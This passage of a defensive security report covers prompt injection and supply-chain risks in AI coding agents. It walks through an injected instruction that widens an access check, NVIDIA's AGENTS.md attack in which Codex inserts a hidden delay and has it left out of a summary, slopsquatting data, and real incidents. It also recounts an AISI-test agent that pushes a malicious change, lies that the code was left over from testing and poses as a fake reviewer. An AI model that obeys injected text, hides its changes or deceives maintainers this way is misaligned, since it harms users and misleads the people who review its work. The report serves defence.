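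Lock files add another difficulty because their contents also depend on what the package registry offers that day. If the agent prepared its change on Monday and one of the packages got a new version on Tuesday, a rebuild on Wednesday may differ for an innocent reason. The gate should start from the company's current lock file, add only the package that Jonas approved, and show him any remaining differences from the agent's lock file. If the gate started from the agent's file instead, a false entry might survive the rebuild, because package managers, the tools that write these files, tend to keep existing entries that still fit.

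The hashes in a lock file don't solve this. The package manager uses them to check that each download matches its entry, but an attacker who can change the address in an entry can also change the hash to match the new file.

Rebuilding a file proves only that it came from its inputs. If the hand-written code contains a payload, the rebuilt file will too, and a compromised tool will produce the same bad output both times. Most images can't be rebuilt. For a logo or an icon, the gate can compare its hash with that of the copy the company's designers supplied, but Jonas has to open any new image.

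### One comparison that weakens an access check

The furniture maker's website has a page that compares what different suppliers charge for the same timber. Only the company's own staff may see it. Each account has a level: 1 for visitors, 2 for suppliers, 3 for buyers such as Marta and 4 for administrators. Jonas asks his agent to add delivery dates to the page. While working, the agent reads a message that a supplier sent through the website's contact form, and the message contains an injected instruction. The difference view then shows this:

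```
 def compare_prices(user, item):
-    if user.level > 2:
-        return price_table(item)
+    if user.level >= 2:
+        return price_table(item, delivery_dates=True)
     return refuse()
```

The second changed line adds the delivery dates, as Jonas asked. The first replaces "greater than 2" with "2 or greater", which affects exactly one kind of account:

| Account | Old rule | New rule | Covered by an existing test |
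|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor, level 1 | Refused | Refused | Yes |
| Supplier, level 2 | Refused | Allowed | No |
| Buyer, level 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Yes |
| Administrator, level 4 | Allowed | Allowed | No |

Any supplier can now look up its competitors' prices. Marta and her colleagues will see a page that works, with the dates they wanted.

### Whether reading, tests or static analysis would reveal it

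*Reading* can reveal the change if Jonas compares the old and new conditions and asks why delivery dates would need a different one. Many review pages highlight the added equals sign, but he also has to remember that level 2 means suppliers, and the file that defines the levels isn't part of the change. He may well miss it if he's in a hurry, because the next line changed for a good reason and he expects to see red and green there. Reading access checks before ordinary code helps, because he then looks at this condition on its own before thinking about dates.

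The existing tests would not reveal it. One signs in as a visitor and checks that access is refused, and another signs in as a buyer and checks that the page loads. Both give the same result under either rule. Programmers tend to test what a feature should do more than what it should prevent.

Pedhapati and Jaiswal, in *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare’s vinext*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. An engineer at the internet company Cloudflare had used AI to rebuild a popular framework for building websites in about a week. Most of the tests that guided the work described what the software had to do. A security tool made by Pedhapati and Jaiswal's employer returned 45 findings. After setting aside minor ones and false positives, they confirmed 24 by hand, though they class a few of these as code quality issues. The count also advertises the tool, but their explanation fits Jonas's case too.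 They argue that when a model works until the tests pass, nothing directs it to protect what the tests leave out.

A third test, which signs in as a supplier and checks for a refusal, would pass on the old code and fail on the new. Jonas should run the tests from the old version of the repository, because an agent that changes a rule can also change its test at the same time.

He can also have a program look for the difference, so that he doesn't have to guess where it is. If the website has 30 pages and four kinds of account, there are 4 × 30 = 120 combinations. The gate can try each one on the old and new code and list those with different results. In this example the list has one line, which shows that suppliers can now open the price comparison. Jonas can judge that line without reading any code, and so could Marta. The method takes more work when access depends on the data, for instance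 if each supplier may see only its own orders. The gate then needs at least two test suppliers, with orders for each.

*Static analysis* tools examine code without running it. They find known dangerous patterns, such as a password written into the code or a stranger's text in a database command. They would not flag this change, because both comparisons are valid and common, and the code doesn't record that suppliers must stay out. Google Cloud similarly notes, about language models that look for flaws, that source code rarely contains the full picture of "unwritten business intent". A model may do better if it also has the company's design documents and they include the rule.

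The company can still make static analysis useful here by adding a custom rule that flags every changed line that mentions `user.level`. The tool can't determine whether the new condition is wrong, but the rule makes sure that someone looks at it. On a website like Jonas's, few changes touch those lines, so the extra alerts add little work for reviewers.

### The delay that NVIDIA's team got into a Codex change

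Jonas's agent read its instruction in a message, but the instruction can also come from a package the program already uses. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in April 2026, demonstrates this. The company's security testers wrote a tiny program that prints "Hello, World!" and gave it a library they had made malicious. They then asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI".

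When Codex built the program, the library ran, detected Codex's environment and wrote a new AGENTS.md file. Codex treated the file as the project's instructions and put a five-minute delay at the start of the program. It also added a comment with a request that any model summarising the change not mention the delay. The summary described the greeting but not the delay. The testers had switched off Codex's internet access, but this made no difference because the library was already on the machine.

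The delay was visible in the code of a program about a dozen lines long. The modified program that NVIDIA prints also still has the old greeting, because the injected file told the agent to ignore the user's request. A reviewer who compared the change with the request would have found an unrequested delay and no change to the greeting. Neither problem would have been apparent from the summary alone.

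Reading instruction files early would probably not have helped in this case, because the new AGENTS.md was *untracked*. Git was not recording it, and such a file doesn't appear in a code change unless someone adds it. To find these files, the gate can list everything in the agent's working folder after the build and report whatever neither Git nor the build tool accounts for.

NVIDIA proposes several measures, and they would not all have worked equally well against its own attack:

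- A separate security agent could examine each change before a person does. However, a comment in the code had just misled the model that wrote the summary, and the security agent would read the same comment.
- Teams could fix the exact version of each package and scan packages before use. Fixing the version keeps out a bad update, but this library was malicious from the start, so only the scan could have caught it.
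- The company could restrict which files an agent may read and write, and protect instruction files with software that blocks unauthorised changes. This addresses the step on which the attack depended, as long as the protection also covers the build, since it was the library that wrote the file.
- Alerts could report unexpected file changes and suspicious code such as time delays. A fixed rule for delays would have fired here whatever the comment said, though programs also contain delays for good reasons.
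- Developers could test models for known weaknesses with garak, and filter what goes in and out with NeMo Guardrails. Both are NVIDIA's own tools.

The testers reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked how it differed from an ordinary compromised package, and whether a reviewer would see the delay in the difference view. NVIDIA replied that reading changes by hand has limits. On 19 August OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency (an outside package that a program relies on), and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", because the attacker must already be able to run code through the package.

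OpenAI is right about this program, since the library was part of the finished product and could have caused the delay by itself. But the reviewer's position changes because the agent copied the payload into the company's own code. Removing the library would no longer remove the payload, and the repository's history shows that one of the company's developers approved it.

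## Checking the packages an agent adds

NVIDIA's malicious library was part of the program before Codex started work. An agent can also add a new library, often with a single line. A *package* is a bundle of code published for others to reuse, and a *registry* is a service that supplies packages by name. Most Python programmers use PyPI, and most JavaScript programmers use npm. A project lists the packages it needs in a short file called the *manifest*. The package manager downloads them and updates the lock file.

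Packages usually need other packages. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a study which found that anyone who installs an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 others, run by 39 maintainers. If Jonas's agent adds one line to the manifest, the website may run code by dozens of strangers, and the difference view shows only the packages' names and hashes. That code may not have been reviewed by the registry either, since anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither reviews first uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). Many packages can also run code during installation, so an agent that installs one to try it out may do harm before Jonas sees the draft.

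### Three ways to get a hostile package

Language models sometimes invent plausible package names, and an attacker can register one and wait for it to be installed. This attack is called "slopsquatting", a word that *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces to a conversation in April 2025. It needs no injected instruction, so the draft can be harmful even if nothing the agent read was malicious.

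*The name is misspelt or resembles a real one.* The agent may have copied the name from a project's setup instructions, where an attacker had changed a letter or left out a hyphen.

A package can be hostile even when its name is correct, and an agent may add it because text it read recommended it. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) argues that planted text can systematically control which packages an agent chooses. In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) summarises a real intrusion in which this happened.

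### How often models invent names

The standard measurement of invented package names comes from Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, published at USENIX Security 2025. They gave programming tasks to 16 models and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They took package names from the install commands in the code, and also asked each model which packages were needed. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registry's January 2024 list.

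The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for the open models. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 different names.

An attacker gains little by registering an invented package name that a model produces only once, but a name that recurs will probably reach other programmers with similar questions. To measure how often names recur, the researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, so a spelling check would miss most of them.

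Churilov ran the same prompts through five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. These figures replace the 4.62% to 6.10% in earlier versions of his paper, which counted some real packages as nonexistent.

The problem has therefore hardly shrunk among the leading commercial models, the best of which already had a rate of 3.59% in 2024, but it has shrunk a lot among the leading open models if DeepSeek's 4.8% is typical. The comparison is rough because Churilov took names only from the models' answers and did not ask for a separate list. Smaller models are still much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found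 that 24.7% of their Python packages were invented. Giving the models relevant information reduced this to 11.5%.

None of these tests covers an agent that can search a registry while it works. The security company TrendAI found in *slopsquatting when ai agents hallucinate malicious packages* that coding agents with live web search invent fewer package names than models on their own.

Churilov also checked whether anyone registers the invented names. Within about six months, 25 of 2,282 (1.1%) had been registered, at least one of them for malware. If 4% of the package names an agent gives are invented and 1.1% of those get registered, about one in 2,300 of its package names is an invented name that someone has registered. This estimate excludes names that attackers had registered before the test, because Churilov had to count those as existing packages.

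### Why it isn't enough that the package exists

A gate can easily look up each new name in the registry. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) built a tool that does this before the agent can write to the manifest. If the package doesn't exist, the tool blocks the change and prompts the agent to use a real one. The tool worked even when testers told the agent to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. The lookup matters because an attacker could later register any invented name left in the manifest.

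But the lookup succeeds as soon as an attacker has registered the name, so it blocks the name only while it is still harmless. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged as suspicious 179 packages that locally run models had recommended. About half did not exist, but the rest did and would pass the lookup. One of these was `skimage`, which is easily confused with the real project scikit-image.

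Download counts are weak evidence too. Bagmar and Saraf report that `sklearn`, an obsolete placeholder, gets 1.7 million downloads a month from people who want scikit-learn. A misspelling of the popular package tqdm appears in more than 960 public lists of required packages.

Agents catch some wrong packages themselves but miss others. Bagmar and Saraf altered the setup files of test projects and tried nine combinations of model and coding tool. The agents caught obvious misspellings in 268 of 270 runs. They did worse with names such as `azurecore`, which lacks the hyphen of the real `azure-core`. Cursor installed the wrong package in 28 of 30 such runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. Across all the name tests, agents installed a wrong package 91 times, and in 68 of those cases they gave a warning only after installing it. Most combinations also accepted packages from an untrusted registry,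 so Jonas still needs to check the download addresses.

### Better checks and what they cost

A gate can compare each new name with those of well-known packages, ignoring hyphens, dots and underscores, so that `azurecore` matches `azure-core`. The list has to be short. PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm 4.2 million, so almost any short name is close to some other one. The comparison will also flag honest add-ons with names similar to the main package. The remaining checks don't depend on spelling:

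| Check | What it can stop | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the package | A name that someone registered recently | A name registered long in advance | Holds up every honest new package |
| Publisher | An unknown account with no public source code | A trusted publisher's stolen account | Someone has to look, and small honest projects look suspicious |
| Release history | A package with a single release, or a sudden release after years of silence | A patient attacker who builds up a history | False alarms for finished or abandoned projects |
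| Waiting period for new releases | A hostile release that others discover within days | A payload that stays inactive for longer | Improvements arrive later, as do fixes without an exemption |
| Internal allowed list | Any package that nobody at the company has approved | An approved package that turns hostile | Constant upkeep, and programmers have to wait |
| Exact version | A hostile release published after approval | A version that was already hostile | No fixes until someone changes the version |

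Publisher checks can include a provenance attestation, a signed record of where and how the package was built. Amazon Web Services notes that several recent attacks produced valid attestations. An attacker who controls a project's build system can produce a malicious package with an accurate attestation.

A *waiting period* works because other people find many malicious releases quickly. In September 2025 an attacker stole one npm maintainer's login and published altered versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had over two billion downloads a week. The community caught them in roughly two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default unless the update fixes a security flaw. Willison lists seven package managers that added or extended a similar setting between September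 2025 and February 2026, so many companies only need to turn it on.

A three-day wait is too short for a package the company has never used. GitHub's examples are popular packages, whose many users help expose a bad release. A slopsquatted package may have almost no users and could stay up for months before anyone examines it. The gate should therefore require a short wait for new releases of familiar packages and a much higher minimum age for unfamiliar ones.

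Waiting before installing a new release conflicts with staying up to date. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 specified an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%, often because they had recalled it from training. Outdated versions can have publicly known flaws. Their tool requires the latest release, which corrected more than 90% of these cases but would also accept a malicious release in its first hours. A gate can instead take the newest release that has passed the waiting period, with an exception for security fixes. That exception should require an entry in a public database of flaws, because an attacker can describe any release as a security fix.

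The gate also has to enforce its decision. In 9 of 30 runs with one type of file, DeepSeek treated the tool's corrections as a possible prompt injection, and it sometimes kept the old version. Opus followed the corrections without objection, and its coding tool had labelled them as coming from a check that the user had installed.

An *allowed list* gives the company the most control. Spracklen and colleagues consider it more effective than a lookup, but call it blunt and reactive because someone has to keep verifying and updating it. The list also has to include the packages that each approved package brings in. This upkeep is manageable for a furniture maker whose website needs a new package a few times a year, but it would slow down a software company that tries out new packages every week.

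*Exact versions* prevent a package from changing after approval. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a script named a package without a version. When a reviewer read the script, the package was harmless or did not exist yet. The attacker could later publish a malicious version, and the unchanged script would install it. A lock file prevents this for the whole set of packages, while an exact version in the manifest covers only the package it names.

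A company that locks its package versions doesn't get security fixes automatically. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined how quickly Java projects adopted security releases of the packages they used. The median delay was 73.2 days for projects where Dependabot proposed an update only after someone had published the flaw, and 10.4 days for those that had set it to propose every new version. The faster projects may simply be better maintained, but a company that locks its versions should still have a tool propose regular updates.

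It should also check the chosen version for known flaws. In 270 runs, none of the agents that Bagmar and Saraf tested refused a version with a published vulnerability.

### A date library with three candidate names

Jonas asks his agent to show delivery dates in each supplier's language. Python's built-in functions normally take the language from the server's settings, so adding a package is reasonable. The agent suggests three packages, all invented for this example. The company requires any package it adds to be at least a year old, and it waits three days before using a new release.

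| Check | `example-dates` | `exampledates` | `example-delivery-dates` |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | Nine years ago | Seven weeks ago | Five months ago |
| Newest release | 4.2.1, yesterday | 1.0.0, seven weeks ago | 0.3.0, two weeks ago |
| Publisher | A project with several maintainers and public source code | An account with no other packages | An account with no other packages, but public source code |
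| Other packages it brings in | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Where the name appears in what the agent read | The manual of the website's framework | Nowhere | A supplier's message |
| Decision | Accept version 4.2.0 | Refuse | Refuse |

All three exist, so a simple lookup would have passed them all.

Jonas accepts `example-dates`, but not version 4.2.1, which was released yesterday. The public database lists no flaw that 4.2.1 fixes, so he uses 4.2.0, which is six weeks old. He runs the same checks on its one dependency, and the lock file records the exact version and hash of both packages.

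He refuses `exampledates` because it differs from the established name only by a hyphen and its publisher is unknown. It doesn't matter whether the model made a mistake or somebody planted the name.

The third package is harder to judge. Its name resembles no other, its latest release has passed the waiting period, and its source code is public. But the package itself is newer than the company's rule allows, and the agent's only source for it was an outside message. The supplier may have honestly recommended a good library. To find out, Jonas would need someone to read the code of 15 packages, and `example-dates` already does what he asked for.

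## What attackers have done outside the laboratory

The table lists six cases in which a payload reached, or nearly reached, people who hadn't agreed to any test. It excludes researchers' demonstrations such as EchoLeak, the Superhuman attack and NVIDIA's work on Codex. Only two of the cases concern a code change that an agent wrote or helped to write, and in one of those a coding agent added a hostile package to a real project. Three others involve altered releases of AI tools, and one involves altered editor extensions.

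| Case and date | Entry point | Who approved what | How it came to light | Known harm | Check that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptMink, a hostile package in a trading program, 28 February 2026 | A harmless-looking package that brings in a malicious one | The project accepted a code change that Claude co-wrote; no sign of a review | A security company traced the package's users | No count of victims or losses | A malware lookup for every package in the lock file |
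| postmark-mcp, an email tool for agents, 17 September 2025 | A copy of a real company's tool | Users had installed the tool; nobody saw the blind copy it added | A security company's scanner flagged the new version | 1,643 downloads of all versions; stolen emails unknown | An exact version, or a comparison of the email sent with the one approved |
| Amazon Q, a coding assistant, July 2025 | An access token with too many rights | No known approver; the release included the change automatically | Researchers noticed it six days after release | None, according to Amazon | A person's approval of every change in a release |
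| GlassWorm, malware in editor extensions, from October 2025 | Publishing tokens that developers had leaked | Nobody; the attackers published under the developers' names | Security companies' scans, and a developer who saw changes he hadn't made | Victims on several continents, number unknown | A scan for invisible characters before publication |
| Cline, a coding agent, 17 February 2026 | A stolen publishing token | Nobody | Not explained in Cline's account | About 4,000 downloads of a release that installed an unrequested program | Releases only from the build system, after a comparison with the reviewed code |
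| myNetwork, an open-source project, July 2026 | A code change offered by an agent in a government test | The maintainer refused it | A student ran the code in isolation | None known | The student's test did stop it |

### A hostile package in a change that Claude co-wrote

The PromptMink case comes closest to Jonas's situation. A code change that named Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author added a new package to openpaw-graveyard, a program that trades cryptocurrency on its own. The security company ReversingLabs found that the package itself contained no malicious code. It offered functions for cryptocurrency projects and depended on many popular packages and a few malicious ones. One of the malicious packages was described as a data validator but sent passwords and keys from the user's machine to the attackers.

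Keeping the hostile code in a separate package protected the lure. When npm removed an earlier hostile package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and pointed the lure to it. The lure kept its reputation, and a reviewer who read all of its source code would have found nothing wrong.

A three-day waiting period would not have helped either, because the replacement was 144 days old when the lure was added to the trading program. Jonas's minimum package age of one year would have excluded both packages. Looking up every package in the lock file would also have excluded them, because ReversingLabs had already listed the replacement as malicious. ReversingLabs sells such checks, but npm's removal of identical code supports the listing.

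ReversingLabs links the campaign to a North Korean group and argues that the packages fooled coding agents more successfully than people. Its evidence for the comparison is thin. It names two projects that used the lure: the trading program and a digital coin whose creator, a bot, mentioned the package on a forum for AI agents. It doesn't report whether anyone reviewed the change. Perhaps nobody did, since the trading program seems to have been an entry in a programming contest.

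### Three AI tools that changed after people had installed them

Many agents use external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, had such a tool on GitHub but had not published it on the package registry npm. Somebody else published a copy there under the name postmark-mcp. According to Postmark, the impostor built up trust over 15 versions, then added code in version 1.0.16 that blind-copied emails to an outside server. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September.

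If Marta's agent had used this tool, her approval view could have listed every recipient in the agent's draft correctly and still missed the extra address, because the tool added it after the agent handed over the message. To guard against this, a gate has to compare what the mail service received with what Marta approved, or send the message with its own code.

The security company Koi Security, whose scanner flagged the new version, guessed that the tool leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gave 300 organisations, and that each lost 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox reports 1,643 downloads in total. Some of those were of earlier, unaltered versions, and one organisation can download a package many times, so Koi's figure is probably too high.

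The altered Amazon Q extension contained text telling the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an attacker used an over-privileged token to put the text into the public source code, and that the release process then included it automatically. The attacker's syntax error kept the text from running, which protected Amazon's customers. CyberInsider reports that the attacker claimed to be exposing "AI security theater".

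Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the release to 17 July and its discovery to 23 July. A company that waited three days before installing updates would still have installed this one three days before the discovery.

Cline used an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands on Cline's build system. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that an instruction injected into a report's title could have let an attacker reach the keys for publishing new versions. The researcher Adnan Khan warned Cline on 1 January 2026, but Cline acted only after he went public on 9 February. It removed the agent within half an hour, then deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Eight days later, someone used the exposed token to publish a release.

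The intruder likely obtained the token through an injection. Rizwan doesn't say so outright, but he credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the system that built the nightly releases.

Only one file in the release had changed from the previous version. It had a new version number and an added line that installed the agent OpenClaw. A reviewer comparing the two versions would have seen this at once. Cline replaced the release after about eight hours, so a three-day wait before installing would have protected every user. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads in those hours.

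Cline now publishes only from its build system and attaches a provenance attestation to each version. This would have blocked an outsider who had only a token, but not necessarily one who could run code inside the build system, as the original flaw allowed. Such an intruder could have reached the publishing jobs through shared temporary files, so Cline has also stopped those jobs from using the files.

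### GlassWorm and the invisible characters

In October 2025, the attackers behind GlassWorm published altered versions of more than a dozen code editor extensions. They hid code in them using the kind of invisible characters that a gate should look for in drafts. Koi Security found that the code stole programmers' login details and searched for 49 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The case is only loosely related to AI, though one extension on Koi's list used the name of the coding agent Cline.

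Most of the altered extensions were on Open VSX, a registry run by the Eclipse Foundation. The foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) traces the attack to publishing tokens that developers had accidentally left in public code. The foundation rejected Koi's description of the malware as a self-spreading worm and considered the matter closed as of 21 October. Koi Security (2025) found three more altered extensions on 6 November, as well as a partial list of victims on the attackers' server.

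The attackers also changed programmers' projects on GitHub. Aikido Security learned of this from a developer who noticed that updates resembling ordinary improvements had been made to his projects in his name. By March 2026 its search had found at least 151 affected projects, and others had already disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* reports that the attackers appear to have used language models to write the harmless-looking part of each change.

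The payload in these projects was a complete program inside text that looked empty. It consisted of variation selectors, so comparing character counts would have exposed it immediately.

### Why PhantomRaven is not in the table

In October 2025 Koi Security described 126 npm packages that had been downloaded 86,000 times and collected information about the machines they ran on. It called the campaign PhantomRaven and argued that the attacker had chosen package names that language models tend to invent, which would make this slopsquatting on a large scale.

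In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026) found 88 more packages. The packages' author then contacted them and said he was a researcher who wanted to show companies that they were vulnerable. Misal and Raj had first argued that the packages behaved like malware, because they collected far more than a test needs and were never labelled as research. They later softened their wording and noted that no passwords or keys appeared to have left anyone's machine.

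Koi also did not show that an AI assistant had recommended any of the packages. Many of the names are real package names with the prefix left out, a mistake a person can make too.

Each of the packages named a web address as the source of one dependency, and npm fetched whatever was at that address at the time. The author later replaced the data-collecting code with a harmless greeting without publishing a new version. A gate should refuse such a dependency, because its author can change the code after someone has approved it.

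### The student who ran the code

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could break into a practice network. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that a real programmer's projects would lead it to its target. It then proposed a malicious code change to one of those projects, myNetwork.

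SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas with no role in the test, then warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent edited the change, claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to merge the change. It also used a second account to pose as a satisfied user who had reviewed the code.

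Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI agent, and he began to doubt his own judgement. He settled the question by running the code on an isolated system and evaluating it with Claude's help, and the maintainer closed the request. The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, states that the agents' attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm.

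The case shows that assurances from accounts without a history give an approver little reason for confidence, and that running a suspicious change in isolation can settle questions that argument can't. But it is weak evidence that ordinary review works, because the warning came from a volunteer who happened to look.

### Which cases involved prompt injection

In the Amazon Q case, the attacker used an ordinary method, misusing a token, to deliver a payload that was an injected instruction. At Cline, the attacker probably got in through an injection, and the payload was an ordinary install command. The agent in the AISI test hid an injection in a bug report on another project by the same programmer, in an attempt to influence his coding agent. There is no report that it worked.

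The postmark-mcp and GlassWorm cases were ordinary supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that the victim already trusts. PromptMink is harder to classify because ReversingLabs suspects that the attackers wrote the lure's documentation to appeal to coding agents, but describes no instruction that an agent obeyed. The documentation worked more like an advertisement than a command, so a filter that detects commands would have let it through.

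None of these cases shows the full sequence from Marta's example, in which an injected instruction puts a payload into a draft and a person then commits it. Attackers may have easier methods, since with one stolen publishing token they can reach thousands of users without fooling any model. Attacks through drafts would also be hard to discover. Security companies constantly scan npm and GitHub, which are public, but nobody outside Marta's company can scan the emails she sends. All six cases involve published code, so they are little guide to attacks through emails, invitations or spreadsheets.

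### Why public cases cannot give a catch rate

We can't estimate the catch rate from the public record, because reviewers rarely announce a routine rejection and can't announce what they missed. Somebody caught the payload in one of the six reported cases, or 17%. If there were another 94 unreported attempts, the true rate would be 95% if reviewers rejected all of them, and 1% if all of them got through.

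Even the five failures provide little evidence about reviewers' attention, because none is known to involve a person looking at the payload and approving it. Three of the attacks bypassed approval, and the postmark-mcp payload was never in the draft.

In its investigation, AISI found unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) cites Anthropic's count for Mythos 5 alone, which is 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. These figures measure how often agents with their safeguards off went beyond the exercise, not how often an approver notices a harmful draft.

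The number of incidents also depends on what is counted. PhantomRaven can be counted as one author or about 300 packages, and PromptMink as one campaign or 60 packages in more than 300 versions. Download counts don't give the number of victims either. The Eclipse Foundation believes that bots made many of GlassWorm's 35,800 downloads, including some that the attackers generated to make the extensions look popular.

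People can also agree on the facts of an attack but disagree about how to classify it. Rizwan calls the payload in the Cline release benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, while OSV (2026), a public database of software flaws, lists the release as malicious code. ReversingLabs reports that PromptMink gave attackers access to users' wallets, but names no victim or loss. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, nevertheless presents the case as "direct harm".

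Searching for code changes signed by an AI model would not produce a reliable count of AI-written changes, because programmers can remove the co-author line and attackers can forge it. Safety's *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"* describes malware that uses stolen access tokens to add its own start-up files to projects, with Claude named as the author.

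## Keeping untrusted content out of the draft

The checks described so far look for a payload in a finished draft, but a company can also control which text may reach which part of the draft while the agent is writing it. Engineers have long done this in other software with *information-flow control*, which labels each piece of data, passes the label on to anything computed from that data, and checks the labels against a fixed rule before each action. If the rule forbids the action, the software blocks it, even if the model is following an injected instruction.

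Labels record from the start where each value came from, which otherwise has to be reconstructed by tracing the fields by hand, as in the earlier invitation example.

### How labels pass from one text to another

A label has two parts. *Integrity* records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and *confidentiality* records who may read it. When an agent combines two texts, the result is untrusted if either text was, and only people who may read both texts may read the result.

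Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with his unanswered emails. One is a preview of the quarterly sales from Priya, and another is from Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet. The permitted readers of a reply based on both emails are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, he would be a permitted reader and the reply could go out. Nobody is attacking Alex in this example, but the rule catches an agent's honest mistake in the same way as a hijacking.

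Language models make labelling harder, because nobody can tell reliably which words in a model's input influenced its answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each answer the combined label of everything the model has read. Once the agent has read one email from a stranger, everything it writes is labelled untrusted. If the agent may send an email only when trusted text led to it, the agent can no longer answer the emails it reads. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, avoid this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

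### CaMeL: a plan made before anyone opens the email

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that Google DeepMind's CaMeL builds on his 2023 proposal to use two models. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A planning model sees the user's request and can use tools, but never sees the quarantined model's output.

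The two models alone don't stop an attacker from changing the data the plan uses. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then sends the document to the attacker, even though the plan hasn't changed.

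CaMeL closes this gap with labels. If the user asks it to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting, it takes these steps:

1. The planning model writes a short program, in a restricted version of the language Python, that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary code and not a model, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and labels it with its source.
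3. The quarantined model extracts the address. The program accepts only something in the form of an email address, and the interpreter gives it the email's label.
4. Before sending, the interpreter applies the rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address isn't one the user's rules already accept, it asks the user.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal that builds on CaMeL, notes that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable and can't add a step to the program. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, acknowledges that untrusted data can still change which branch of its program runs. If one branch sends an acceptance and another a refusal, an attacker might get the wrong one sent.

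Labels can also miss information that leaks through the agent's behaviour. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a program that uses a secret number to decide how many times to request a web page. Each request is harmless, but the count in the site's log reveals the number.

### FIDES: hiding text until the agent needs it

In FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, a planning model chooses one step at a time and receives each result before choosing the next. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it under a variable name and shows the model only the name. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted.

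If the quarantined model can answer only with a yes or no, or a choice from a short fixed list, its answer carries only a few bits. Free text has room for a new instruction. FIDES can record the form of the answer in its label, so a rule can let the agent act on a yes or no from an untrusted email but not on a sentence from it. For instance, the agent can find out whether an email asks for a meeting without reading the email itself.

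Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted text influenced neither the choice of action nor its details, and it may send data only to people entitled to read it. The second rule doesn't prevent a hijacking by itself, but it limits what the hijacker can obtain. Companies can loosen the first rule for particular fields. For example, a messaging tool might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the message, which is roughly what an email agent needs.

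### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

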